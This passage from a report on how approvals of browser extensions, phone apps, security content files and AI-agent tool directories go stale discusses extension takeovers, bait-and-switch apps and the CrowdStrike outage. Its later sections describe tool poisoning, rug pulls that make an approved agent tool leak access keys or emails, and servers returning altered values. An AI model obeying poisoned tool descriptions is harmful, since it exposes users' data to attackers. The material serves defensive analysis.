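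Cyberhaven's response was hundreds of times faster than the discovery of ShadyPanda, probably partly because an honest developer knows which versions they have published and wants to remove a false one. When the attacker owns the extension, nobody on the inside has any reason to raise the alarm.

A check on the account, such as asking a second employee to confirm each release, could have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, but it wouldn't stop a buyer or a patient author, who control their accounts legitimately. A check on ownership would catch only the sale. A good code review could catch any of the three, because the attacker always has to submit a new version, but it may fail if that version fetches its harmful code later.

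Ownership checks would also raise many false alarms. Chaudhry and colleagues followed 209,167 Chrome extensions that were in the store at some point between June 2022 and March 2025. The author's name changed on 20% of the extensions that Google labelled malware, compared with 11% of all extensions. But of the 23,033 extensions whose author's name changed, only 235, about 1%, were malware. A user who got a warning each time would soon learn to ignore it.

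The same signal is more useful to the store. Those 23,033 extensions come to about 23 a day, and Google could have a person examine the first update after each change. It would be better still to start from the transfers themselves, which the store processes, because a changed name often just means a company has rebranded, and a buyer may keep the old name. On Edge, the old owner's name stays on the listing until the new owner publishes an update, according to Microsoft's instructions for transfers.

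### How many extensions turn harmful

ShadyPanda and RedDirection are known failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often approved extensions turn harmful. Chaudhry and colleagues' data give a rough upper limit for malware that Google recognised. Google labelled 1,175 of their 209,167 extensions (0.56%) as malware, and only 641 of those changed version during the study. So at most 641, or about 1 in 326 of all the extensions, turned harmful through an update in that time. The real number is probably lower, because many of the 641 may have been harmful before they were updated.

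The risk to a typical user could be higher than that suggests, because attackers and users both prefer popular extensions. Hsu and colleagues found that a quarter of malware extensions had more than 5,000 users, while three quarters of harmless ones had 220 or fewer.

Hsu and colleagues' data contain far more malware: 10,426 of about 253,000 extensions, or 4%, from July 2020 to May 2023. But 30 developers produced well over a third of it. One of them had 1,041 extensions removed, many of them near-identical wallpaper programs. These look more like malware that passed its first review than good extensions that changed later. Google responded to the study by saying that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. That figure is compatible with a higher share over three years.

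Malware that gets into the store can stay there for months. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, recorded the store's contents every day for four years and found a median of 282 days between a malware version's release and its removal. Hsu and colleagues, who measured from the last update, found an average of 380 days. Antivirus companies seldom noticed the malware either. In Moreno and colleagues' data, 95% of the malware extensions had never reached VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs.

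These delays apply to malware that survived the first screening. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, an older study by Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues at Google, reported that the company removed half of all malware within 25 minutes of its creation. An outsider who checks the store once a day would miss most of those removals. So Google may remove crude malware quickly and still take nine months to remove the kind that matters here.

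Moreno and colleagues also give a median of 581 days for all extensions that broke the store's rules, but part of that time passed before there was any reason to remove them. Most of the large groups they examined were wallpaper extensions, and Google did not ban near-identical copies of those until June 2021. A wallpaper extension from 2020 could have followed every rule at release and broken one a year later without changing.

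Hsu and colleagues found that about 60% of the extensions in the store had never received an update. A bad update therefore can't have compromised them, but nobody has repaired them either. Half of the extensions that researchers had found to be vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later.

An extension that one store removes as harmful may stay available in others. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions that stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. They reported the seven that were still malicious in December 2025, and Microsoft removed five within a day. Eleven is a small number, and the researchers were looking for such cases, so the finding is weak evidence about Edge as a whole. But it suggests that Microsoft could have removed these extensions about a year and a half sooner,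 on average, by checking Google's removals, which are public.

According to Malwarebytes, Microsoft removed 119 Edge extensions in 2026 after discovering the campaign behind them. The extensions had 2.6 million downloads and offered working features for a while before secretly fetching malware.

### What it costs to review every update

Mozilla staff review every update to the Firefox browser's Recommended extensions before users receive it. Mozilla can do this mainly because it keeps the list short, with on the order of a hundred extensions out of just under 57,000 in the Firefox store. If each one had an update every two weeks and each review took an hour, the work would take about 2,600 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. The hour is a guess, and a password manager would need far more.

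Doing the same for Chrome would be a much larger job, though perhaps not impossible. Moreno and colleagues recorded 902,532 versions of 366,617 extensions in four years. Excluding one version of each extension leaves about 536,000 updates, or 367 a day. Google would need about 79 full-time reviewers if each update took an hour to review, and around 630 if each took eight hours. Neither figure includes new extensions or rejected versions.

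The number of submissions has also grown since then. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that monthly registrations of new developers more than doubled in a year, as AI made extensions easier to write. In April, *PSA* (Benz, 2026) apologised on Google's behalf for long waits for both new extensions and updates. By August, Bay reported that review times were back to normal. Google had changed how it sets priorities and, by default, limited new developers to publishing two extensions. Google didn't say whether reviewers were now spending less time on each one.

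Slow reviews can also hurt users, because a security fix waits in the same queue as every other submission. This is a milder form of the patch dilemma in Common Criteria, since the delay is days or weeks, while a laboratory might take a year.

Firefox doesn't publish the reasons for removals, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't use its records to compare how often Mozilla's Recommended extensions and the rest of its store have turned harmful. Mozilla's reviewers would also face the same difficulty as Google's with an extension like Clean Master, whose harmful code came from a server after the update had passed review.

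## App-store approval and code loaded afterwards

Phone app stores have the same gap that let the Chrome extension Clean Master fetch harmful code from a server after its update had passed review. Before users can install a new version of an app, Apple and Google review its package, which is the file that the developer uploads and the phone installs. But much of what an app does depends on things outside the package, such as responses from the developer's server, and the developer can change those at any time without submitting a new version.

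### What the stores check

Apple scans each submission for malware, and its staff review it using software that flags suspicious changes. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions reviewed that year and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23%. Apple (2025) reported 7.7 million reviewed and 1.9 million rejected for the year before. The company attributes the growth to AI tools that make apps easier to write.

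Most of these rejections don't seem to involve malware. Apple cited the "performance" section of its rules in about 1.35 million of them and the "safety" section in only 151,159. The performance section mostly covers problems like crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate descriptions, but it also includes the rules on hidden features and downloaded code. Nearly 800,000 of the rejected submissions were updates to existing apps, so Apple does screen updates as well as new apps.

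Google runs more than 10,000 automated safety checks on every app it publishes, and also has human reviewers. In 2025 it kept 1.75 million apps that broke its policies out of its store, Google Play.

Both companies also act against apps after publication. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect software periodically scans the apps on users' phones. If it finds a harmful one, Google can warn the user, disable the app or delete it automatically. Apple can stop some apps from opening. In one month of 2026, it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside approved stores. Apple's transparency report does not include a count of approved apps that the company later disabled on users' phones.

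Fast removal matters because changes spread quickly. Apple reports that about 98.5% of app updates install automatically, so users rarely decide whether to accept a particular one.

### iRecorder

An app store can review every version of an app and still miss a malicious one. iRecorder, a screen-recording app for Android, contained nothing harmful when it appeared on Google Play on September 19, 2021. *Android app breaking bad* (ESET, 2023) reports that the developer added malicious code in version 1.3.8, around August 2022, which could copy files from the phone and send them elsewhere. By March 2023 the app had more than 50,000 installs. Google removed it after ESET, a security company, reported it.

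The app was therefore clean for about eleven months and then harmful for at least seven. People who had installed the clean version were also exposed once they updated. A screen recorder has an obvious reason to ask for access to recordings and the microphone, so users who checked its permissions would have had little reason to be suspicious.

Google was right to approve the 2021 version of iRecorder, and that version never changed. Google's failure was letting version 1.3.8 through, since the harmful code was in the package and a better review might have found it. iRecorder is only one known case, so we can't use it to estimate how many approved Android apps later become harmful. ESET, which sells protection against such apps, found no evidence linking the app to a particular group.

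### Changes that never pass through review

Suppose the calendar company also publishes a phone app, and Apple approves it in January. In March the company's server could send the app advertisements, a link to a different payment page, or an instruction to turn on a feature that had been in the package, switched off, since January. Honest developers routinely use such feature switches, for example to test a new screen on 1% of users or to turn off something that keeps crashing. Apple requires developers to keep their servers running during the review, so its staff see how the app behaves with the server as it is that week.

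In 2013, researchers showed that an approved app could behave differently from what its reviewers had seen. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) describes an app that the team wrote at the Georgia Institute of Technology with deliberately hidden weaknesses. After Apple approved it, they installed it on a few of their own devices and made it misbehave by remote control, according to Consumerist's *Researchers Find Way To Sneak Malicious Apps Through iOS App Store* (2013). They withdrew it from the store at once. Virus Bulletin's *Greetz from academe* (2014) adds that they confirmed nobody else had downloaded it and told Apple months before publishing. Apple said it had changed the iPhone's operating system in response.

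The app assembled its harmful behaviour from pieces of code already in the approved package. Comparing the installed app with the approved one would therefore have revealed no difference, and a ban on downloading new code would not have prevented the attack. But this was a single app, built by specialists and tested on an operating system that is now 13 years old. It shows that the attack was possible then, but says little about how often criminals used it.

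Criminals used simpler methods. *Understanding Illicit UI in iOS apps Through Hidden UI Analysis* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes "Chameleon" apps, which showed Apple's reviewers harmless screens and switched to different ones once they were in the store.

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary apps, such as puzzles or calculators, and then changed to commit financial fraud. That is about a third of the apps Apple removed that year, if its total includes them. Apple also rejected about 22,000 submissions that year for hidden or undocumented features. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many deceptive apps pass the first review.

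Apple removed 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch fraud, or one for every 37 of the 2.17 million apps in the App Store. At most 1 in 326 Chrome extensions turned harmful through an update over almost three years. These figures don't show that phone apps go bad far more often, because Apple's count includes apps that fraudsters published and lost within the same year, and a fraudster may submit the same trick hundreds of times. Apple also doesn't say how long the apps were available or how many people installed them. If it removed most of them within a day, the damage was probably small. Nor does Apple distinguish between apps that had the fraudulent part in the package all along, which a more careful review might have caught, and apps that changed through a server.

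### What the rules allow

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require apps to be self-contained. An app may not download or run code that adds or changes features, and it may not contain hidden or dormant features. Developers must describe every change specifically in their notes to reviewers. Apple revised the guidelines on October 16, 2026, and a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* mentions no change to the rule on downloaded code.

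The main exception is for software built with web technology. An app may offer small games, chatbots, plug-ins and "mini apps" that are not in the package, as long as the developer takes responsibility for them and gives Apple an index of them. Apple encourages this business, and in November 2025 it started a programme that lets apps hosting mini apps sell things through Apple's payment system (MacRumors, *Apple Announces App Store Mini Apps Partner Program*, 2025).

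Google has a similar rule. Its *Device and Network Abuse* policy prohibits apps from Google Play from updating themselves by any other route or downloading executable code from anywhere else. The ban doesn't apply to code that runs inside another program and can reach the phone's functions only indirectly, such as JavaScript on a web page. Such code still must not allow violations of Google's other policies, but Google can hardly check in advance how a web page will change.

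AI has made Apple's rule harder to apply. "Vibe coding" apps let people describe an app in plain language and have an AI model write it, and some run the result on the phone straight away. The approved app is then running new code that no reviewer has seen. Apple blocked updates to two popular vibe coding apps, Replit and Vibecode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026).

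A third, called Anything, launched on the iPhone without trouble in November 2025. Apple began blocking its updates in December and removed it on March 26, 2026 for breaking the rule on downloaded code, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*. While the updates were blocked, users still had the version with the disputed feature, and the developer could not send them bug fixes.

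Nobody seems to have accused Anything of harming its users. The feature Apple objected to appears to have been the app's main purpose, so by Apple's later reading the approval was a mistake from the start. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* points out that Apple was also acting against potential competitors. It describes a compromise in which Replit would show the new app in a separate web browser. The same unreviewed code would run on the same phone, but outside the app Apple had approved.

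### Are apps from official stores safer?

The best argument for app stores is that getting apps elsewhere is riskier. In 2025 Google's scanning software identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. It also blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from sources such as websites and messages.

These figures are counts, so they don't show which source is riskier. That comparison would require the share of installs from each source that turn out to be harmful, and Google gave no matching figure for malicious apps inside its store. The 27 million may also include many near-identical copies, since making another takes an attacker almost no effort. People who install apps from strange websites may also take more risks, so even a comparison of rates would partly reflect differences between the users.

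The number of blocked apps does not show how well review works either. Google's count fell by about a quarter, from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports the company's explanation that its defences deter people from submitting bad apps. Apple's rejections rose over the same period, and Apple presents that as a sign of vigilance. Either company could be right about its own store, but a store would also report fewer blocked apps if its reviewers had started to miss more bad ones.

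Official stores are still probably safer. An attacker who has to pass even an imperfect check has more work to do and can lose the account afterwards. Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that deceptive apps continue to get past Apple's review "from time to time", but the store could still be much safer than the open internet. The published figures for 2025 aren't enough to show how much safer it is.

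### CrowdStrike's faulty file

An approved program can also fail because of content it downloads after approval, even when nobody intends harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

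CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike puts each new version of Falcon for Windows through WHQL, Microsoft's certification programme for such software. But attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions, so the company also sends out content files that specify what the installed program should look for.

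The company treated the two kinds of update very differently:

| | New version of Falcon | New content file |
|---|---|---|
| WHQL testing | Every version | Only the files in use when a version was tested |
| Release | In stages, starting with CrowdStrike's own computers | To all customers at once |
| Customer's control | Could stay one or two versions behind | None |

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in version 7.11, released in February 2024. That version introduced a new type of content file that could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. This was harmless at first because the early files set no condition on the 21st piece, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July additions set such a condition, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing piece.

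Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests accepted anything in the 21st place. The tool that checked new files before release assumed the program would supply all 21 pieces, so it passed the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on a stress test from March and four earlier successful releases. None of these had exercised the broken part.

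The certified driver was the same on the day of the crash as it had been in February, but the content around it had changed. The driver already contained the flaw, and an examiner could have found it by testing a more demanding file. The flaw that certification missed became dangerous only when the deployed state no longer matched the tested state, 142 days after the release.

CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is technically correct, but configuration data can change a program's behaviour just as much as code can, so rules that restrict only downloaded code are inadequate.

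Certifying every content file through WHQL would probably have been too slow for a product that has to respond to new attacks. Certification also wasn't needed to catch this fault, which appeared as soon as the program next used the new instructions. Loading the file on a few ordinary test computers would very likely have exposed it. CrowdStrike now tests each new set of instructions this way. It has also corrected the mismatch and made the program check how many items it has before reading one.

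CrowdStrike also now releases content files in stages, and customers can choose when to take them. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had it. If the first stage had reached only 1% of those machines, and CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing in stages means that most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, but Microsoft decided that this was worth it. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects, and CrowdStrike says it meets the new requirements.

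### Approving more than the package

A stricter review of packages might have stopped iRecorder, but it would do little about an app whose package stays the same while its server changes. Similarly, WHQL could have recertified an unchanged Falcon every week without testing the July file.

One remedy is to check the fetched material as well. This suits CrowdStrike because the company makes the files itself and can hold each one back until it passes. It is harder for an app store, because a server can generate a different response for each user on request, so there may be nothing fixed to review in advance. Hosted tools for AI agents have the same problem, and they have hardly any package to review.

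Another remedy is to limit what fetched material can do, whatever it contains. Apps must get Apple's permission before giving mini apps access to the phone's built-in functions, and the user's consent each time they share data with a mini app. Google's exception for web code depends on a similar limit. Microsoft has been building a way for security products to run outside the kernel, and in June 2025 it announced a private preview for its partners. A bad content file could still crash a security product running outside the kernel, but it should be much less likely to crash the whole computer. Microsoft also offers automatic repair for machines that fail to start.

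Such limits don't go out of date when the content changes. A reviewer can check once that a mini app cannot reach the user's photos, and that stays true of next month's mini apps as long as the app that hosts them doesn't change. But these limits do little against fraud. A calculator that turns into a fake investment service needs no special access to the phone if it can get a user to type in a card number.

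## Directories of tools for AI agents

A hosted tool for an AI agent has hardly any package to review, so a directory can freeze little except the tool's definition. The definition both describes the tool and instructs the model. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the model treats tool descriptions as trusted when it plans what to do. If the calendar company adds "check the user's contacts first" to a description, many agents will start checking contacts, although nobody has installed new code.

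Even an innocent edit to a tool's description can have this effect. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned a trip from Beijing to Shanghai with a train-ticket tool. With the original description, the agent searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. When a new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up the codes first, searched for trains between only two stations, and scored 5 out of 10.

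Directories regulate how developers describe their tools. OpenAI requires descriptions to be accurate and forbids descriptions written to steer the model towards one app's tools over another's. Anthropic requires descriptions to match precisely what a tool does, and bans hidden instructions. A directory can check a description when the developer submits it, but the developer can change it later.

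### Rug pulls

On April 1, 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned of "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains harmful instructions for the model. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner meant to catch tool poisoning and "rug pulls", in which somebody makes a tool harmful after users have approved it. Willison (2025) quoted an early example in which a user approves a safe-looking tool on the first day, and by the seventh it is sending the user's access keys to an attacker.

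A tool can change while its description stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also includes changes to the server's code, dependencies or network address, and series of small edits that each look harmless. A dishonest developer can skip the change notices that the MCP standard recommends.

In the best-documented case, Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, announced in September 2025 that somebody had impersonated it with a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The package, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through Postmark. Its first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. These emails could include invoices and password-reset links.

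The 15 versions spanned only about two days, although Koi Security, which discovered the change, wrote that the tool had become part of developers' daily work during that time. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the harmful one to September 17. The package was gone from npm by September 25, but installed copies kept running until their owners removed them. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 downloads a week, which doesn't show how many people used the package or lost data.

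Nobody had certified postmark-mcp, so it is not an example of a certification decaying. The package also used Postmark's name falsely from the first day, and a check of the publisher's identity could have caught that before the harmful update. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), says the harmful behaviour began in version 1.0.16. According to Snyk, the only notable difference between the last harmless version and the final one was in the program's code, so comparing their tool definitions would have shown no change.

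### How often tools change

Ordinary updates are so common that a rug pull is easy to hide among them. Liu and colleagues tested MCP servers from 1,869 code repositories, all remotely accessible through the hosting platform Smithery when selected, every week for twelve weeks. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, so 28% fewer servers worked at the end than at the start. They blame most of the failures on faulty deployments.

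Servers outside such platforms may disappear even faster. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers found on the open internet were unreachable about three days later. Many seem to have been temporary installations on shared hosting.

Liu and colleagues also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers, about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. The most common changes were reworded descriptions and new tools. The histories vary in length, so these figures can't be converted into a monthly rate.

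The figures show that a review of the first version would now accurately describe only a minority of the tools. None of these changes counts as harm, since a server that has shut down can't steal anything and most modified tools are probably better than before.

Entries in the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, appear to change less often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that three quarters of the entries never changed. About 12% of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period changed during it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined a copy of the whole registry from August 2026 and found that 4,547 of its 21,643 servers had changed what they advertised from one version to another. That is 21%, close to the quarter of entries that changed in Bharti's study.

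But the registry doesn't store tool definitions. An entry contains a description of at most 100 characters, along with details such as where to find the server or its package. Both studies count only changes to these entries, and a developer could replace every tool on a server without changing its entry.

Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the entry's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had such a change, but a new description counts as one, and 36.4% had new descriptions. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

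Servers change most often when they are new. Among the servers in Kraishan's data that changed at all, the median server first changed on the day of its release. Bharti found that new entries changed at least three times as often in their first week as in their tenth. A directory that reviews a tool on the day it arrives is therefore reviewing it when it is most likely to change, and a second review a few weeks later would probably be more useful than one a year later.

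Bharti also runs an automated scanner that publishes a safety verdict on each registry description. In July 2026, 747 of its 18,543 live verdicts (4%) referred to text that was no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the developer had changed the description after the scan. In the other 379, the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry, so its verdict was already out of date when issued. More frequent scans would have helped with the first group, but the second group required the scanner to check the age of its input, and Bharti has since added that check.

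### How agents cope with changed tools

A harmless change can still spoil an agent's work. Liu and colleagues tested 12 AI models on 201 tasks using tools from 123 servers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rewrote the servers in five rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of change the team had seen in real updates. A separate model graded the agents' work from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes | Drop |
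|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% |

Adding new tools and rewording descriptions lowered scores the most, by about 0.96 and 0.81 points respectively. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, perhaps because it left less to confuse the agent. The three models scored almost the same on the original tools, so a test on those tools alone would not have shown which model handled change best. Newer models may handle it better than all three.

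Liu and colleagues simulated these changes, but they also ran a smaller check, with 86 tasks on 50 older versions of real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the older versions than on the current ones, and the other two models also did worse. They take this as confirmation that the problem exists outside the simulation. But if real updates made servers harder for agents to use, the agents should have done better on the older versions.

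A more likely explanation is that the tasks fitted the current versions best, so a change in either direction lowered the score. The experiments show that a score measured with one set of tools may not hold for another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify the agent along with its tools. If this explanation is right, the experiments don't show that updates make tools worse for agents.

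### What the directories allow

OpenAI at first froze the definitions of published tools. In *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a developer on its forum quoted the rule that tool names, signatures and descriptions "are locked for safety". To change any of them, developers had to submit a new version, wait for approval and then publish it. This is why the edited description jbrodriguez asked about never reached users.

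The lock also covered the small displays that an app shows inside a chat, but not the server. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI replied that "all actual tool calls still make their way to your live server". A developer therefore needed approval to publish a new display but could change what the server did with users' data without approval.

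Developers complained mainly about review delays. One developer in the thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps* had waited almost two months to fix a small display bug in an approved app. Another said their first review took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection, which OpenAI reversed on appeal. An OpenAI employee apologised and said the company had deliberately slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle more submissions. People whose apps were approved quickly have little reason to post in the thread, so we can't estimate the typical wait from it.

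Users could also get errors if a developer changed the server so that it no longer matched the frozen definition. Shay-NoodleSeed raised the lack of notices in *MCP App updates / notification*, and the reply confirmed that ChatGPT did not prompt users to update or alert administrators when an app needed review.

By November 2026 OpenAI had replaced the lock with daily scans. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that OpenAI scans each published server and automatically releases eligible changes that pass its checks. It judges each tool separately. If it holds a change to an existing tool, agents keep using the definition it approved earlier. A new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. Developers can request an immediate scan or appeal against a finding, but automatic updates pause during an appeal.

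Agents keep using a tool's approved definition until the new one passes the automated checks, so a bad definition doesn't go into use while it waits for the daily scan. The weak point is the quality of those checks, and OpenAI's guidance gives no error rate for them. A tool's first submission must still go through a fuller review, for which the developer supplies five tests of what the tool should do and three of what it should refuse or handle safely.

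Anthropic tells connector developers that they can change their tools by updating the server, without resubmitting. Only changes to the listing details, including the displayed tool names, need a reviewer's approval. This avoids the delays that angered OpenAI's developers and lets security fixes reach users at once, but harmful changes can reach them just as quickly.

Anthropic is fairly candid about the limits of the labels in its directory. "Verified" means that Anthropic has tested a connector's tools and found that the connector met its policy "at the time of review". Anthropic warns that the label isn't a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. A "Community" connector has passed an automated scan but hasn't been reviewed in depth, and Claude reminds the user of this before connecting. Anthropic also promises "ongoing reviews" of listed software in its policy,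 but doesn't say how often.

Plugins, which are packages of files that can include instructions and programs for the agent, get stricter treatment. Anthropic runs the same validation and security scan on every version, and keeps offering the last published version if a new one fails. Plugins may be treated differently partly because a directory can save a plugin's files but not a program on somebody else's server. But a directory can at least save and re-check the definitions of hosted tools, as OpenAI's system does.

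The official MCP Registry does not promise that the servers it lists are safe. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They rely on package registries such as npm and on other directories to check servers more closely. This policy is defensible for an open catalogue with few staff, as long as nobody treats a listing as a certificate of safety. A listing does give some evidence of who published a server because, as Bharti explains, each name belongs to a GitHub account or a verified internet domain.

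### When a calendar reader learns to send invitations

Suppose that one Monday the calendar company adds a "send invitation" function to its read-only tool.

| Directory rule | When agents can use the new function | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original lock | After resubmission, approval and publication, possibly weeks later | Agents can still read the calendar |
| OpenAI's rule in November 2026 | After a scan finds it and OpenAI approves it, possibly the same day | Agents can still read the calendar |
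| Anthropic's rule for connectors | As soon as the company updates its server | There is no wait |
| The MCP Registry's rule | As soon as the company updates its server | There is no wait, and the entry may never change |

OpenAI's current rule handles this best, if its checks work. But OpenAI checks for problems with the tool, and a function that sends invitations isn't a problem in itself, so OpenAI might properly approve it within a day. A user who had connected a read-only tool would then have one that can email their colleagues, and might have preferred to be asked first.

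The calendar provider may be the one that asks the user for permission. If the user allowed the company only to read the calendar, the provider should refuse to send the invitation until the user grants more access. But if the company already got full access in January, to save trouble later, the provider has no reason to ask again. Browser extensions that can read every page from the start have the same problem.

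A Verified connector in Anthropic's directory would presumably keep its checkmark on that Monday, at least until the next review. The company would also have to update the tool names on its listing, and the reviewer who approved that edit might notice the new function.

### A changed server behind an unchanged definition

Now suppose the company leaves the tool's definition unchanged, but the "read calendar" function starts copying appointments to an advertising firm. OpenAI's daily scan would find the same definition as the day before. Anthropic lets the developer change the server without asking, and the MCP Registry never had the definition. All three could keep listing the tool, just as they could have listed the harmful version of postmark-mcp if they had compared only its definition.

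Reviewers who try out the tool may not notice either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask the developer to supply a test account. This is practical, since reviewers shouldn't use a real customer's data, but it lets a dishonest developer recognize the reviewers' account and make the tool behave well for it. The "Chameleon" phone apps, which showed Apple's reviewers harmless screens, exploited a similar weakness.

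An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that an agent may notice little when its tools are altered. They gave an agent 16 tasks that used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing, then replaced the servers with altered ones that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 of the 16 tasks, but the errors were not apparent from its success scores.

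The team then tried a defence that used the original tools' recorded answers to a set of test requests. Before the agent used a tool, a checking program repeated those requests and blocked the tool if its answers differed too much. The number of affected tasks fell from 15 to 9, and the check never blocked an unaltered tool. The remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour the test requests never triggered. One converts many units at once, and the team's program could generate only seven different test requests for it, none of which included a changed conversion.

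This method works for calculators because the right answer stays the same. A calendar's answers change whenever somebody books a meeting, so the checker would need a test calendar that nobody else edits. The method also can't detect a tool that returns the correct appointments but sends a copy to an advertiser, because every answer would still match. Signed definitions and public logs would help prove what the company promised, but they wouldn't detect the copying either.

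### Harmful servers and skills in open marketplaces

Researchers have measured how many harmful tools the open marketplaces contain, with widely varying results. Some looked at MCP servers and others at skills, which are folders of written instructions for an agent, often with programs for the agent to run. A skill works within the agent's existing session, so it can reach whatever files and passwords the agent can.

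| What researchers examined | Number examined | What they found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers in the official registry, August 2026 | 14,353 | 0 with openly harmful instructions in tool descriptions | 0% |
| Skills in two marketplaces, July–August 2026 | 6,309 | 338 that an AI model judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |
| Skills in an earlier, larger collection | 98,380 | 157 confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |
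| Skills on ClawHub, February 2026 | about 5,900 | 1,184 attributed to one campaign | about 20% |

Kraishan searched the servers' source code for known patterns of tool poisoning and found none. This is good evidence that crude tool poisoning is rare in the registry, but the search would have missed disguised instructions, as well as harmful descriptions on live servers whose published code was clean. Kraishan also could not get the code of about a third of the registered servers.

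Carelessly built servers are much more common. The search flagged at least one serious weakness in 11.1% of the servers, most often a failure to check who was connecting. Kraishan checked 294 findings of all kinds by hand, judged 56% of them correct, and lowered the estimate for serious weaknesses to about 7.6% of servers. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding, but the changes may not have caused the weaknesses, since a developer in a hurry is likely to produce both.

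The 5.4% figure for skills comes from *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). An AI model read each skill, and the researchers ran nearly all of them in an isolated environment. About a third of the skills that raised concern openly offered hacking tools, which a security tester might want. Without those, the share would be about 3.6%. The verdicts also varied somewhat between scans, with a repeat scan of 89 skills giving the same verdict only 84% of the time. The researchers left out the most and least popular skills, so they don't present 5.4% as the rate for either marketplace.

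Pandey and colleagues also summarise the study of 98,380 skills, which had a much higher standard of proof. Its researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. That is a minimum, because they did not run the other 94,000. Much of the difference between this rate and the other study's 5.4% probably arises because the other study counted suspected cases.

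The ClawHub campaign shows how quickly a marketplace's rate of malicious listings can rise. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) attributes at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish one. *SkillGate* (2026) puts the campaign at roughly 20% of all listed skills, which gives the table's total of about 5,900.

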